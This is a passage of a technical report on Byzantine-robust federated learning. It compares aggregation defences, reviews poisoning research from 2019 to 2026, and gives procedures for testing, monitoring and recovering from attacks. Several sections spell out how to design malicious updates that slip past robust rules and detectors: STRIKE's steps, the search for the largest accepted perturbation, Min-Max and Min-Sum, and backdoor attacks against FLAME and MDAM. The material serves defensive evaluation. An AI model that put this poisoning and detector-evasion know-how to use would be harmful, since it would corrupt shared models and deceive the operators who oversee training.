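Any two groups of $n-f$ reports share at least $n-2f$ members, so their averages can't differ as much as the original reports did. With the ten reports and $f=3$, each 0 is averaged with six other zeros and stays 0, while each 1 becomes the average of three ones and four zeros, or 3/7. This shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.43. A report of 1,000 can't affect the mixed zeros, because it isn't among their nearest neighbours. Mixing therefore doesn't reduce the number of attackers that the following rule can tolerate, and the theory covers any malicious share below one half. Mixing needs a value for $f$ and takes about as much computation as Krum.

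The value of $f$ also affects how much influence a minority keeps. When $f=3$, the median of the mixed reports is still 0. When $f=1$, each group has nine members, the mixed reports are 2/9 and 3/9, and their median is 0.22. The mean of all ten reports is 0.3, so the minority keeps most of its influence. An operator who raises $f$ to allow for unlucky client sampling, as recommended earlier, therefore also discards more of the honest clients.

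In theory, mixing changes a rule's $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. With 50 clients, one of them malicious, this reduces Krum's guaranteed $\kappa$ from about 6.1 to 1.2. With five malicious clients the bound is 6.9, slightly worse than the 6.75 for Krum alone, so the proof shows a benefit only when attackers are few.

The experimental results are more favourable. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and gave each client mostly images of a few digits. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy over five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98% accuracy.

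| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These are again the best accuracies during each run, not the final ones. Bucketing beat mixing for the geometric median under three of the five attacks, but it failed badly under the other two. On CIFAR-10, two malicious clients out of 17 were enough for the Little is Enough attack to keep bucketing with either median at about 10% accuracy, while every rule with mixing did much better.

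### What more training can remove

More rounds may not help a run that has levelled off at a high loss. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, which assumes $B=0$, splits the remaining gradient into an optimisation error and a Byzantine error. The optimisation error shrinks slowly as clients compute more gradients. In the non-convex case, when sampling noise dominates, halving it takes 16 times as many gradients. The Byzantine error stays the same however many gradients they compute. The paper proves lower bounds for both errors and gives methods that nearly match them, so better optimisation can speed up training but can't reduce the Byzantine error.

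Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended the analysis to general $B$ and separated noise from heterogeneity. Up to constants, the floors for the squared gradient are

$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ without momentum},\qquad \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ with worker momentum},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest client's gradient. So more rounds remove the optimisation error, momentum removes the part of the floor that comes from noise, and the part that comes from heterogeneity remains.

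Ruan and colleagues also proved that these floors are tight for a given $\kappa$, so the choice of rule matters. With 50 clients, $f=5$ and $B=1$, the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ of 0.84 gives a floor above $5G^2$, while the best possible $\kappa$ gives $0.14G^2$. However, their lower bound uses a rule built to be as bad as its $\kappa$ permits, so a real rule with the same $\kappa$ may do better.

Their experiments separated the two causes by training on MNIST with 17 honest clients and no attack. When the clients' data differed greatly and batches were large, momentum made almost no difference, and every robust rule did worse than plain averaging. When the data were similar and each batch was a single image, the robust rules did much worse than averaging if momentum was not used, and adding momentum closed the gap. With four malicious clients, very different data and small batches, momentum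 helped under every attack but never closed the gap completely.

### When the largest group is misleading

Most robust aggregation rules favor updates that lie close together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, argue that this is a mistake when clients' data differ. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 honest clients and plotted the updates from six random rounds. In each plot, a dense group of honest updates lay to one side of the mean of all honest updates. The plotting method distorts distances, so the plots don't show how large the offset is.

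Their attack, STRIKE, places the malicious reports inside that group:

1. Compute the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the honest reports. The dense group usually lies on the median's side of the mean.
2. Select the $n-2f$ honest reports that lie farthest in that direction.
3. Send the average of the selected reports, shifted further from the honest mean, but by no more than the spread within the group allows.

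The selected reports and the $f$ malicious ones make up $n-f$ reports, the number of honest reports that a robust rule is designed for, so the other $f$ honest clients look like the attackers. This happens in the ten-report example when malicious clients send three of the zeros. The attacker needs to know the honest reports or have good estimates of them.

The table compares STRIKE with the most damaging of six older attacks when 20% of clients were malicious. The left-hand figure is the accuracy under the most damaging older attack. ImageNet-12 is a 12-class subset of ImageNet, FEMNIST contains handwritten characters divided by writer, and DnC is a form of spectral filtering.

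| Rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6 → 42.9 | 52.7 → 27.2 | 62.1 → 22.1 |
| Median | 49.2 → 48.3 | 51.4 → 43.0 | 58.4 → 55.2 |
| Geometric median | 53.6 → 52.9 | 59.7 → 43.3 | 66.2 → 39.4 |
| Centred clipping | 51.0 → 50.7 | 11.4 → 8.3 | 72.1 → 18.9 |
| DnC | 60.8 → 59.2 | 59.8 → 53.4 | 75.4 → 17.6 |

On CIFAR-10 most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs, but on the other two datasets STRIKE was usually far more damaging. Centred clipping scored 21% or less on ImageNet-12 under every attack, including weak ones, which suggests that its clipping limit didn't suit the task.

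Mixing lowered accuracy against STRIKE on ImageNet-12, from 43.0% to 39.6% with the median, from 43.3% to 40.4% with the geometric median and from 53.4% to 38.9% with DnC. This makes sense because mixing pulls every report towards its closest neighbours, which gives a dense group more weight. Mixing's good worst-case results on MNIST came from tests against five other attacks.

Liu and colleagues don't test a remedy, but they suggest that defences which make clients' data more alike could weaken the attack. Its advantage over older attacks did shrink as the data became more similar. However, the server can't redistribute data that clients keep private.

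### Separate models for different clients

A server that can give clients different models doesn't have to choose between 0 and 3/7. With clustered models, it groups clients whose updates are similar and trains one model per group. In the ten-report example, the clients who sent 0 get a model that suits them, and so do those who sent 1. Karimireddy and colleagues cite two defences from 2019 and 2020 that use clustering designed to tolerate outliers.

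Attackers can exploit clustering by choosing which group to join. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and one honest group has 15 members. If all 10 imitate that group, they make up 40% of the resulting cluster. If the honest group has 10 or fewer members, the attackers make up at least half, and no general guarantee of robustness is possible. The small groups that clustering is meant to protect are therefore the easiest for attackers to take over. Small groups also have fewer gradients to average, so their averages are noisier.

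Personalised training also lets clients differ, because each client trains its own model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. This gives the least protection against attacks to clients with little data, who have the most to gain from shared training. Suppose each example adds 1 to the curvature of a client's loss, and the penalty has curvature 10. If attackers move the shared model by some distance, the model of a client with $m$ examples moves by $10/(m+10)$ of that distance, which is about 1% for a client with 1,000 examples and half for a client with 10.

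## Testing a defence against attacks designed for it

How well a defence scores depends on which attacks the tester tries. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran two backdoor attacks against FLAME, a defence that groups clients by the direction of their models. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 10% of the clients were malicious. An older attack that ignores FLAME's checks made the model give the attacker's label to 1% of the pictures with the trigger. An attack designed around those checks raised this to 95%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 92%.

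Many published defences have never been tested against attacks designed for them. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 40% of them used simplistic attacks, and about 30% used only the MNIST dataset, on which models are hard to poison even with a weak defence.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the attacker model: how many clients the attacker controls, what it sees, whether it writes gradients or only supplies data, and what it wants.
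2. Train without attackers, once with plain averaging and once with the defence.
3. Run standard attacks, such as reversed gradients, A Little Is Enough, PoisonedFL and flipped labels.
4. Design an attack for this defence, assuming that the attacker knows how it works.
5. Repeat the strongest attacks with more malicious clients, with more varied client data and with different client sampling.
6. Change when the attack starts and stops.
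7. Repeat each setting with several random seeds.
8. Report the worst result in each setting next to the clean one.

Runs without an attack show how much the defence itself lowers accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 honest clients whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. If a Krum run reached 45% under attack, the attack would account for about two points of the drop from 86.6% and Krum itself for about 40.

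Step 3 includes flipped labels because researchers often test model poisoning and data poisoning separately. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, criticises this habit. Standard attacks also reveal programming mistakes, since a defence that fails against a simple reversed gradient probably has one.

When varying the number of malicious clients, the tester should keep the defence's setting for $f$ fixed and let the true number rise past it. If the server samples clients each round and the operator sets $f$ as advised earlier, a short test will almost never include a round with more than $f$ malicious clients. The tester can force one such round and check whether the model recovers.

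Differences between clients' data can make an attack look weaker than it is. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) measured harm as the drop from clean accuracy, the accuracy without an attack. The drop shrank as clients' data became more different, but clean accuracy also fell, leaving less accuracy for the attack to remove. Reports should give accuracy with and without the attack, not just the difference.

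Most published attacks run in every round, but a real attacker can choose when to attack. In the threat model of *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each malicious client decides every round whether to attack or to behave honestly and gain trust. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious and each attacks half the time. An operator who sets $f=5$, the average number of attackers per round, will have too low a value in 38% of rounds. Setting $f=10$ is safe but discards more honest reports than necessary in most rounds.

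Two other attack schedules test for outcomes discussed in this report. An attack that covers only the first few percent of training, after which honest clients finish the run, tests whether the attacker can cause a lasting change of basin. An attack that starts when the gradient is already small tests whether a weak attacker can hold the model in place.

The number of seeds matters most when an attack either works completely or not at all in a given run. Suppose an attack pushes the model into a poor basin in 10% of runs and does nothing in the others. A test with five seeds would miss it 59% of the time, and a tester needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Clean and attacked runs should share their seeds, so that they start from the same parameters and use the data in the same order.

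### How to design the attack

Most adaptive attacks solve the same problem in every round, which is to move the aggregate as far as possible from the honest update while still passing the rule. The attacker estimates the honest mean $\bar g$, picks a harmful direction $p$, and sends

$$m = \bar g + \gamma p$$

with the largest $\gamma$ that the rule accepts. Common choices for $p$ are the reverse of $\bar g$ and the reverse of its signs. To find $\gamma$, the attacker can simulate the rule on its own machine and search by halving the step each time. Yang and colleagues needed only four or five tries per round.

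Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, introduced this approach against robust rules. If $R$ is the aggregate without an attack, $R'$ the aggregate with one and $s$ the vector of signs of $R$, their attacker maximises

$$\langle s,\; R - R'\rangle .$$

Fang and colleagues searched for malicious updates that push each parameter against the direction in which honest training would have moved it. They tailored the search to Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. On MNIST, the attack on Krum raised a neural network's error rate from 11% to 75%. They point out that this doesn't contradict the aggregation rules' proofs, because the proofs bound the error only up to an unknown constant.

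In another defence, the server discards the client models that most increase the loss on a validation set. This worked against the attack tailored to the trimmed mean but not against the one tailored to Krum, so testing a defence against a single adaptive attack is not enough to show that it is robust.

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that don't require the attacker to know the rule. They replace "the rule accepts $m$" with a general condition that $m$ is no more unusual than the honest reports $g_i$. The conditions are

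$$\max_i\|m-g_i\| \le \max_{i,j}\|g_i-g_j\| \qquad\text{(Min-Max)},$$

$$\sum_i\|m-g_i\|^2 \le \max_i\sum_j\|g_i-g_j\|^2 \qquad\text{(Min-Sum)}.$$

In the earlier example, the five honest clients sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The largest gap between any two of these values is 0.7, so under Min-Max the malicious clients send 0.70, 0.7 below the highest value. Under Min-Sum they send 0.64. Krum never returns less than 0.70 when two malicious clients send the same value, so here Min-Max does as much harm to Krum as an attacker who knows the rule could.

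Both conditions allow $m$ to be farther from the honest mean when the model has many parameters. In the model with a million parameters and noise of 0.01 in each, either attack can place $m$ about 10 away from the honest mean, in any direction. Yang and colleagues reran the 2021 attack on CIFAR-10, apparently with 20% malicious clients. Accuracy was 9% with Krum, 31% with Multi-Krum, 33% with the median and the trimmed mean, and 35% with Bulyan.

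The condition has to match what the server can check. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers clients who add noise to their own reports for privacy. In one such protocol, a client must send one of two values for each parameter, and the server would notice anything else. The attacker therefore always chooses the more harmful value, while honest clients choose partly at random. In protocols that accept any number, a malicious client can leave out the noise. A failed run is also harder to repeat here, because each client has a limited privacy budget and may have spent it.

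Distance from the honest mean is only a rough measure of harm. To test for a false minimum, the tester should choose $m$ to minimise the aggregate's norm once the gradient is small. To test for a poor minimum, the tester should point $p$ from the current model towards a known bad one, such as a network first fitted to random labels. None of the published attacks described here sets $m$ or $p$ in these ways.

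### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Yang and colleagues also attacked MDAM, a defence that averages the $n-f$ client momenta that lie closest together. The PoisonedFL tests did not include a defence that uses worker momentum. The table shows how often a trigger produced the attacker's label, first with an older distributed backdoor attack and then with the adaptive one. The adaptive attacker knew the aggregation rule and the honest gradients. In these tests, $\beta$ was 0.9.

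| Defence and malicious share | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, 10% | 1 → 95 | 18 → 79 | 31 → 92 |
| MDAM, 10% | 1 → 1 | 3 → 67 | 43 → 83 |
| MDAM, 20% | 1 → 99 | 5 → 81 | 68 → 89 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about three points of its normal level under the adaptive attack, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the attack. With 20% malicious clients, raising the momentum $\beta$ from 0 to 0.99 reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 71% on Fashion-MNIST and from 91% to 71% on CIFAR-10, but only from 95% to 92% on FEMNIST. This agrees with the earlier argument that momentum shrinks the shift an attacker can hide but doesn't remove it.

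Mouri and colleagues designed XFED, an attack in which malicious clients do not communicate with each other. Each one sees only its own data and the models that the server sends out. It computes an honest update and adds a perturbation in the opposite direction. It sets the size of the perturbation from the shared model's movement in past rounds, taking the median movement in each coordinate plus four times the typical deviation from that median. The server sends every client the same models, so all the attackers choose the same size.

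The next table gives test accuracy with 20% malicious clients, averaged over the last tenth of each run. The CIFAR-10 runs used AlexNet, an older image classifier, with 50 clients for 255 rounds. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under any of eight attacks, including Fang and colleagues' attack where it applied. SignGuard is a filter that examines the signs of the entries in each update.

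| Defence | MNIST, clean → XFED | CIFAR-10, clean → XFED | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0 → 13.6 | 86.5 → 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Median | 94.6 → 82.4 | 82.4 → 56.3 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 → 79.5 | 80.4 → 29.2 | 28.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6 → 82.1 | 81.6 → 59.6 | 59.1 |
| SignGuard | 95.3 → 14.1 | 83.9 → 55.5 | 55.5 |
| FLAME | 93.3 → 14.1 | 84.3 → 16.7 | 16.7 |
| FreqFed | 94.3 → 13.5 | 81.3 → 51.5 | 51.5 |
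| FLTrust | 95.5 → 88.1 | 80.2 → 71.4 | 70.8 |

On MNIST, the median and Multi-Krum did far better than three newer, more elaborate filters. FLTrust did best on both datasets, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it where the server can collect a small trusted dataset. That dataset has to be representative, though. On Purchase, making the classes in the trusted dataset more imbalanced reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%.

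Zhao and colleagues tested their boundary-based attack, presented at AAAI 2026, in a setting closer to training on phones. They used 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, sampled 10% of them each round, and trained for 2,000 rounds. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the attack was 16% with the median, 54% with Multi-Krum, 80% with a defence called RoseAgg, and 82% with FLAME.

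Older attacks did more damage to the last three of these defences. FLAME fell to 23% under FedPerturb, a 2023 attack that alters a small selection of parameters. Testing with only the newest attack would have made FLAME seem safe. RoseAgg fell to 56% under another older attack, and Multi-Krum fell to 10% under Min-Max.

The attack's strength is difficult to assess further because the paper states only that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Its main table also omits accuracy without an attack.

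Results for the same attack and defence can differ greatly between papers. On CIFAR-10 with the median as the defence, A Little Is Enough left accuracy almost unchanged in Xie and colleagues' tests of PoisonedFL, but reduced it to 64% in Mouri and colleagues' tests and to 26% in Zhao and colleagues'. PoisonedFL reduced accuracy under FLTrust to 11% in its inventors' tests, but only to 74% in the XFED tests. The XFED runs, at 255 rounds, may have been too short for PoisonedFL. *SoK* warns that inconsistent configurations like these cast doubt on comparisons between papers.

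### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that most of this literature assumes far too many malicious clients, up to 25% in attack papers and up to 50% in defence papers. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations and trains its word predictions by federated learning, so 25% would mean about 250 million compromised phones.

They therefore tested much smaller shares with plain averaging. They used attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, including new ones they designed to be stronger than earlier attacks.

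| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

With existing robust aggregation rules, even 1% malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Norm clipping protected the model as well as rules that need more computation. Limiting how much data each client contributes was very effective against data poisoning.

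These results make a good case for using defences that need little computation in very large systems, but they don't support the paper's further claim that plain averaging is highly robust. On FEMNIST, one malicious client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by ten points. In a population of a billion, that share is 100,000 phones, a large but plausible number for malware to infect. If the server samples 50 clients per round, it will pick a malicious one about once in 200 rounds, or about 50 times in a run of 10,000. By the argument in Blanchard and colleagues' Lemma 1, that client can move an undefended average anywhere each time it is picked. The experiments measure the harm done by certain attacks, which is less than an attacker could do, and they leave out targeted attacks.

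One reply to the objection is that an attacker doesn't have to compromise anybody's phone. PoisonedFL and Cao and Gong's 2022 MPAF attack both use fake clients, which an attacker can run cheaply on emulators or virtual machines. To make up 1% of a run, the attacker needs about ten million fake clients if there are a billion honest ones, but 101 if there are 10,000. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 60 fake clients were enough against most of the defences.

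Client verification may work well for an app that can check a phone's identity, but it is much harder in open-participation training, where anyone with a suitable computer can join. The attacker's share in such training depends mainly on how much computing power it can rent compared with everyone else. Measurements of that share are hard to find, so an operator has little basis for assuming it is low.

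Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough. They argue that malware could compromise many real devices, which would pass verification, and that with XFED the attacker doesn't need to coordinate them. But avoiding coordination doesn't make the devices easier to compromise. Their main results still use 20% malicious clients, which would mean 200,000 devices in a run with a million. In their tests on MNIST, 5% was enough to break five defences, including FLAME and FreqFed, but that is still 500 times the smallest share of malicious clients in Shejwalkar and colleagues' table.

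In a small federation, a single member can be a large share of the clients, as when one hospital out of five is 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues think attacks there are unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Those safeguards make an attack less likely, but testing with 1% of clients malicious is meaningless when there are only five. An operator should estimate the share an attacker could control from how hard it is to add or take over a client in that run, then test at that share and at a few times that share.

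### Common flaws

Several weaknesses recur in published tests, and a reader can check for most of them in a few minutes:

- The models are small. The attack studies above used image classifiers and small networks for tabular data, so they give little evidence about language models. An attacker's room to hide also grows with the number of parameters.
- There is only one seed, or no sign of how much results vary between seeds.
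- The defence knows $f$. Many tests give the rule the true number of attackers, which no operator has.
- Nobody tuned the attack to the defence, or someone tuned it using the wrong setting.
- Accuracy at the end is the only measure. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues against relying on a single number of this kind, since results also depend on the type of data, the model and how stable the attack is over time. The best accuracy reached during a run is weaker still. Telling a stuck model from one that has diverged requires the measurements described in the next section.

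### Reviewing one result

Yang and colleagues say that their attacks break centred clipping, and their tables are detailed enough to check this claim closely. The attacker takes an honest gradient and adds its reversed signs, scaled so that the length of the result reaches the clipping limit $\tau$. The runs lasted 200 rounds and used small convolutional networks, or ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. In one of the most striking results, accuracy on FEMNIST fell from 92% to 10% with $\tau=10$ and 5% malicious clients, even though the server also applied bucketing.

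A reviewer might first ask whether $\tau=10$ was a sensible limit. The table shows accuracy without an attack and the lowest accuracy under any attack when 5% of clients are malicious.

| τ | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 → 78 | 12 → 8 | 87 → 80 |
| 1 | 84 → 80 | 40 → 21 | 94 → 83 |
| 10 | 84 → 69 | 66 → 19 | 92 → 9 |

On FEMNIST, a limit of $\tau=1$ gives slightly better clean accuracy than $\tau=10$, and the model withstands the attack far better. The collapse at $\tau=10$ is therefore partly due to a loose limit. With 20% malicious clients, however, the model collapses at $\tau=1$ as well. On CIFAR-10, none of the limits works, because those tight enough to restrain the attacker also prevent the model from learning.

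They evidently tested a different rule from the one Karimireddy and colleagues tested. As the paper describes it, their version is ordinary norm clipping, without the reference point or worker momentum that Karimireddy and colleagues use. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, final accuracy hardly depended on the clipping limit $\tau$, whereas in this paper a limit of 0.1 leaves CIFAR-10 accuracy near chance even without an attack, presumably because the average gradient can never be longer than 0.1.

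The tailored attack wasn't the strongest one either. It keeps each report just within the limit, although the server clips longer reports rather than rejecting them. A report within the limit still contains the honest gradient, but a much longer one consists almost entirely of reversed signs and keeps that direction after clipping. On CIFAR-10 with $\tau=10$ and 2% malicious clients, the tailored attack left accuracy at 64%, while reports ten times longer reduced it to 10%.

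The experiment behind that last figure should be repeated, however. When the malicious share rose from 2% to 5%, the same overlong reports left accuracy 22 points higher, at 32%, so more attackers appeared to do less harm. The tables don't show the spread between seeds, but such a large gap in the wrong direction suggests that single results vary a lot.

The researchers need to explain some other numbers. They say centred clipping used 50 clients, but 5% of 50 isn't a whole number. Some attacked models scored 0% on Fashion-MNIST, where guessing would give 10%, possibly because of a numerical failure. They describe FEMNIST as having 62 classes, but collapsed models scored about 10% on it. Clean models scored over 90%, compared with 83.4% in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests. Those scores would better fit a version with ten classes.

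The results show that norm clipping with a loose limit gives little protection, since with $\tau=100$ and 5% malicious clients accuracy fell to about 10% on all three datasets. They don't show whether centred clipping fails. Testing that would require running the original rule with worker momentum, choosing $\tau$ on clean data, including the overlong reports, and repeating each setting with enough seeds to tell a real effect from a bad run.

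## Monitoring a run and recovering from an attack

The server can tell a false minimum from a poor one, and detect slower attacks, only if it began keeping records before the attack.

### What to record

Four measurements are useful in most runs. Two of them need trusted data.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on trusted data | Divergence, or a plateau at a high loss | A new learning rate, or trusted data unlike the clients' data |
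| Agreement between the aggregate and a trusted gradient | A steady push away from descent | Small gradients late in training, or momentum that lags behind |
| Each client's influence, summed over rounds | A client that keeps pushing one way | Honest clients with unusual data |
| Drift between checkpoints | Endless drift or slow steering | Early training, when honest gradients also keep one direction |

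The server should measure the trusted loss on the same examples every time, so that differences between examples mostly cancel when measurements are compared. If the losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, the average loss over a fresh sample of 10,000 examples varies by about 0.01, enough to hide the climb of 0.0013 to the ridge in the tilted double well. For targeted attacks, the operator also has to test for specific unwanted behaviour.

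Agreement between gradients is usually low even without an attack. The earlier model has a million parameters, noise of 0.01 in each, and 45 honest clients. If the true gradient has length 1 and the trusted batch is as large as one client's, the cosine between the trusted gradient and the honest average is only about 0.055. If the true gradient has length 0.1, the cosine is below 0.001, the typical size for two random vectors. The operator should therefore set the alarm level from earlier rounds of the same run and average the agreement over many rounds.

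To measure a client's influence, the server can recompute the aggregate without that client and add up the differences over time. Other detectors compare clients with a profile of normal behaviour. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) learns the profile during initial rounds that it assumes contain no attackers, an assumption that fails if an attacker acts early. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) compress and decompress each update, record how it changes, and trust clients less the further they are from the majority. With 9 of 25 clients malicious, their method had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 settings and came within 1.7 points of the best in the rest. However, it assumes that honest clients hold similar data.

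When attackers are rare, many of the clients flagged by even a good detector are honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a detector flags nine of them along with 1% of the honest clients. It flags about 19 clients in total, and about half of them are honest. A flag is a reason to investigate a client or reduce its weight, but permanent exclusion should require more evidence.

To detect drift, the server can divide the distance between two checkpoints by the total length of the steps between them. With independent noise alone, this ratio is about 0.10 over 100 steps and 0.01 over 10,000. If attackers add a constant shift one tenth the size of the noise to each step, the ratios become 0.14 and 0.10, so weaker shifts can be detected over longer windows. The server can also use the checkpoints and step lengths to distinguish a stuck model, which hardly moves, from a diverged one,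 whose steps and parameters usually keep growing.

### Telling a false minimum from a poor one

The definitions suggest a test: continue training from the suspect checkpoint with gradients that the attacker can't influence. The model should leave a false minimum and stay at a poor one. This is a deduction from the definitions and not an established procedure, but an operator could carry it out as follows:

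1. Copy the suspect checkpoint and clear the optimiser's momentum. With $\beta=0.99$, 37% of the old momentum is still there after 100 rounds, including whatever the attackers put into it.
2. Measure the true gradient by averaging trusted gradients over many batches.
3. Train several copies on trusted gradients alone, each from a slightly different random starting point.
4. Judge the copies by their loss on trusted examples that they didn't train on.
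5. Repeat the test from a checkpoint believed to be good, as a control.

The server has time for step 2 because the model has stalled, but the length of the averaged gradient is misleading. Suppose the noise in one batch's gradient has length 10. An average over 80 batches then has a length of about 1.1, whether the true gradient has length 0.1 or zero. The server can instead average two separate sets of 40 batches and take the inner product of the two averages. The noise in the two sets is independent, so the expected result is the true squared length, which is 0.01 in the first case and zero in the second. With a million parameters, the standard deviation of the result is about 0.0025, small enough to tell the two cases apart.

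The random starting points in step 3 matter because a model can take a long time to leave a crest or saddle even when no attacker is holding it there. In the double well with a learning rate of 0.1, descent from $\theta=0.05$ reaches 0.5 in about 25 rounds. Starting from $\theta=0.0005$ takes about 48 more rounds. On a gentler saddle with $\eta\lambda=0.01$, each tenfold reduction in the starting distance adds about 230 rounds, so a false minimum could look real in a short test.

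The opposite mistake can happen when a model fits its training data but behaves badly on new examples. Trusted examples it has never seen may then produce a gradient that moves it, even though it was at a real minimum of the training loss. Trusted data with a different mix of examples can also pull a model away from a good minimum. The control in step 5 should show this. Where possible, the gradients should come from vetted clients using the original training data.

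In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained poisoned MNIST models on clean examples for 100 epochs and needed about 1,000 examples to match their own recovery method. The error was much higher when the mix of digits in the clean examples differed from that in the training data. So clean gradients can repair a poisoned model, but they didn't establish whether the model had been stuck, or at what kind of point. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, Assumpcao and Villas (2025) found that training may not regain its accuracy after a severe attack. That would be consistent with a poor minimum, but they used a small network with 12 clients and didn't measure gradients or curvature.

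Curvature can add evidence. The server can find how the gradient changes along a direction $v$ by computing it at two nearby points:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla F(\theta+hv)-\nabla F(\theta-hv)}{2h}.$$

The full Hessian of a billion-parameter model would have $10^{18}$ entries, too many to compute directly. But the difference between two nearby gradients gives an estimate of the curvature along one direction. Repeating this estimate with improved directions can help find the one in which the loss curves downwards most. A hundred repetitions take 200 gradient computations, on batches large enough that noise doesn't swamp the difference. Clearly negative curvature where training has stalled indicates a saddle or crest. In a large model, failing to find any is only weak evidence that none exists, because a shallow downhill direction is hard to find among steep upward ones.

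Measuring a loss barrier requires a clean checkpoint to compare against. Evaluating the loss at 30 points between the two models, as Frankle and colleagues did, takes 30 passes over the data but no gradients. The loss falls all the way from the false minimum at $\theta=0.05$ to the minimum at 1. It rises and then falls between the two minima of the tilted double well. In a large network, a curved path of low loss may still connect two models when the straight line between them crosses a barrier.

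### Choosing a response

If the model leaves the poor region once the malicious gradients are gone, the server can exclude the attackers, clear the momentum and continue from the same checkpoint. Near a saddle, randomly perturbing the parameters, as ByzantinePGD does, could save hundreds of rounds. The operator should still test the model for planted behaviour, which can persist regardless of how the average loss changes.

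If the model stays in the bad basin, the simplest repair is to roll back to a checkpoint from before it changed basins. But as Cao and colleagues point out, the server doesn't know in which round the attack happened. It can test a checkpoint by training honestly from it and seeing which minimum the model reaches. If the model changed basins only once, a binary search over 1,000 checkpoints finds the change in about ten such runs. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model takes 4 TB at four bytes per parameter.

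If no checkpoint is early enough, the operator can try to push the model out of the poor minimum. A random perturbation has to be large enough to get the model over the surrounding ridge, and it may leave the model somewhere worse. Momentum, data augmentation and weight penalties are worth trying before a full restart, although they may not work from every bad starting point. Retraining from the original starting point without the attackers is the most dependable option, but it requires the most work from the clients.

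### Rebuilding a model from stored updates

FedRecover retrains from the original starting point but has the server estimate most of the clients' work. During the original run, the server stores the shared model $\bar\theta_t$ and each client's update $\bar g_t^i$ in every round. After a detector has identified the malicious clients, the server removes them and trains again, estimating what each remaining client would have sent at the new model $\hat\theta_t$:

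$$\hat g_t^i=\bar g_t^i+\tilde H_t^i(\hat\theta_t-\bar\theta_t).$$

Here $\tilde H_t^i$ is the server's approximation of the client's Hessian, inferred from how that client's recent exact updates changed. When Cao and colleagues replayed the old honest updates without this correction, the models did little better than guessing, because clients had computed those updates at poisoned models.

To stop estimation errors from building up, clients compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the scheduled updates alone take about 11% of the original work. This is consistent with the 88% saving measured on MNIST, where 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor under the trimmed mean. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, with a test error of 7%,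 the same as full retraining.

It also stayed close to retraining when the detector missed up to half of the malicious clients or wrongly accused up to half of the honest ones. The exception was plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the malicious clients. Both methods used the same flawed list of attackers, though, so this doesn't mean detection errors are harmless.

In theory, the recovered model ends up at most $2M/\mu$ from the retrained model, where $M$ bounds the error in an estimated update and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. This bound assumes a strongly convex loss, which has only one minimum, so it doesn't guarantee which basin the model reaches when there are several. Storage is the main practical constraint. The experiments needed up to 200 GB, and a billion-parameter model with 50 clients and 1,000 rounds would need about 200 TB at four bytes per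 number.

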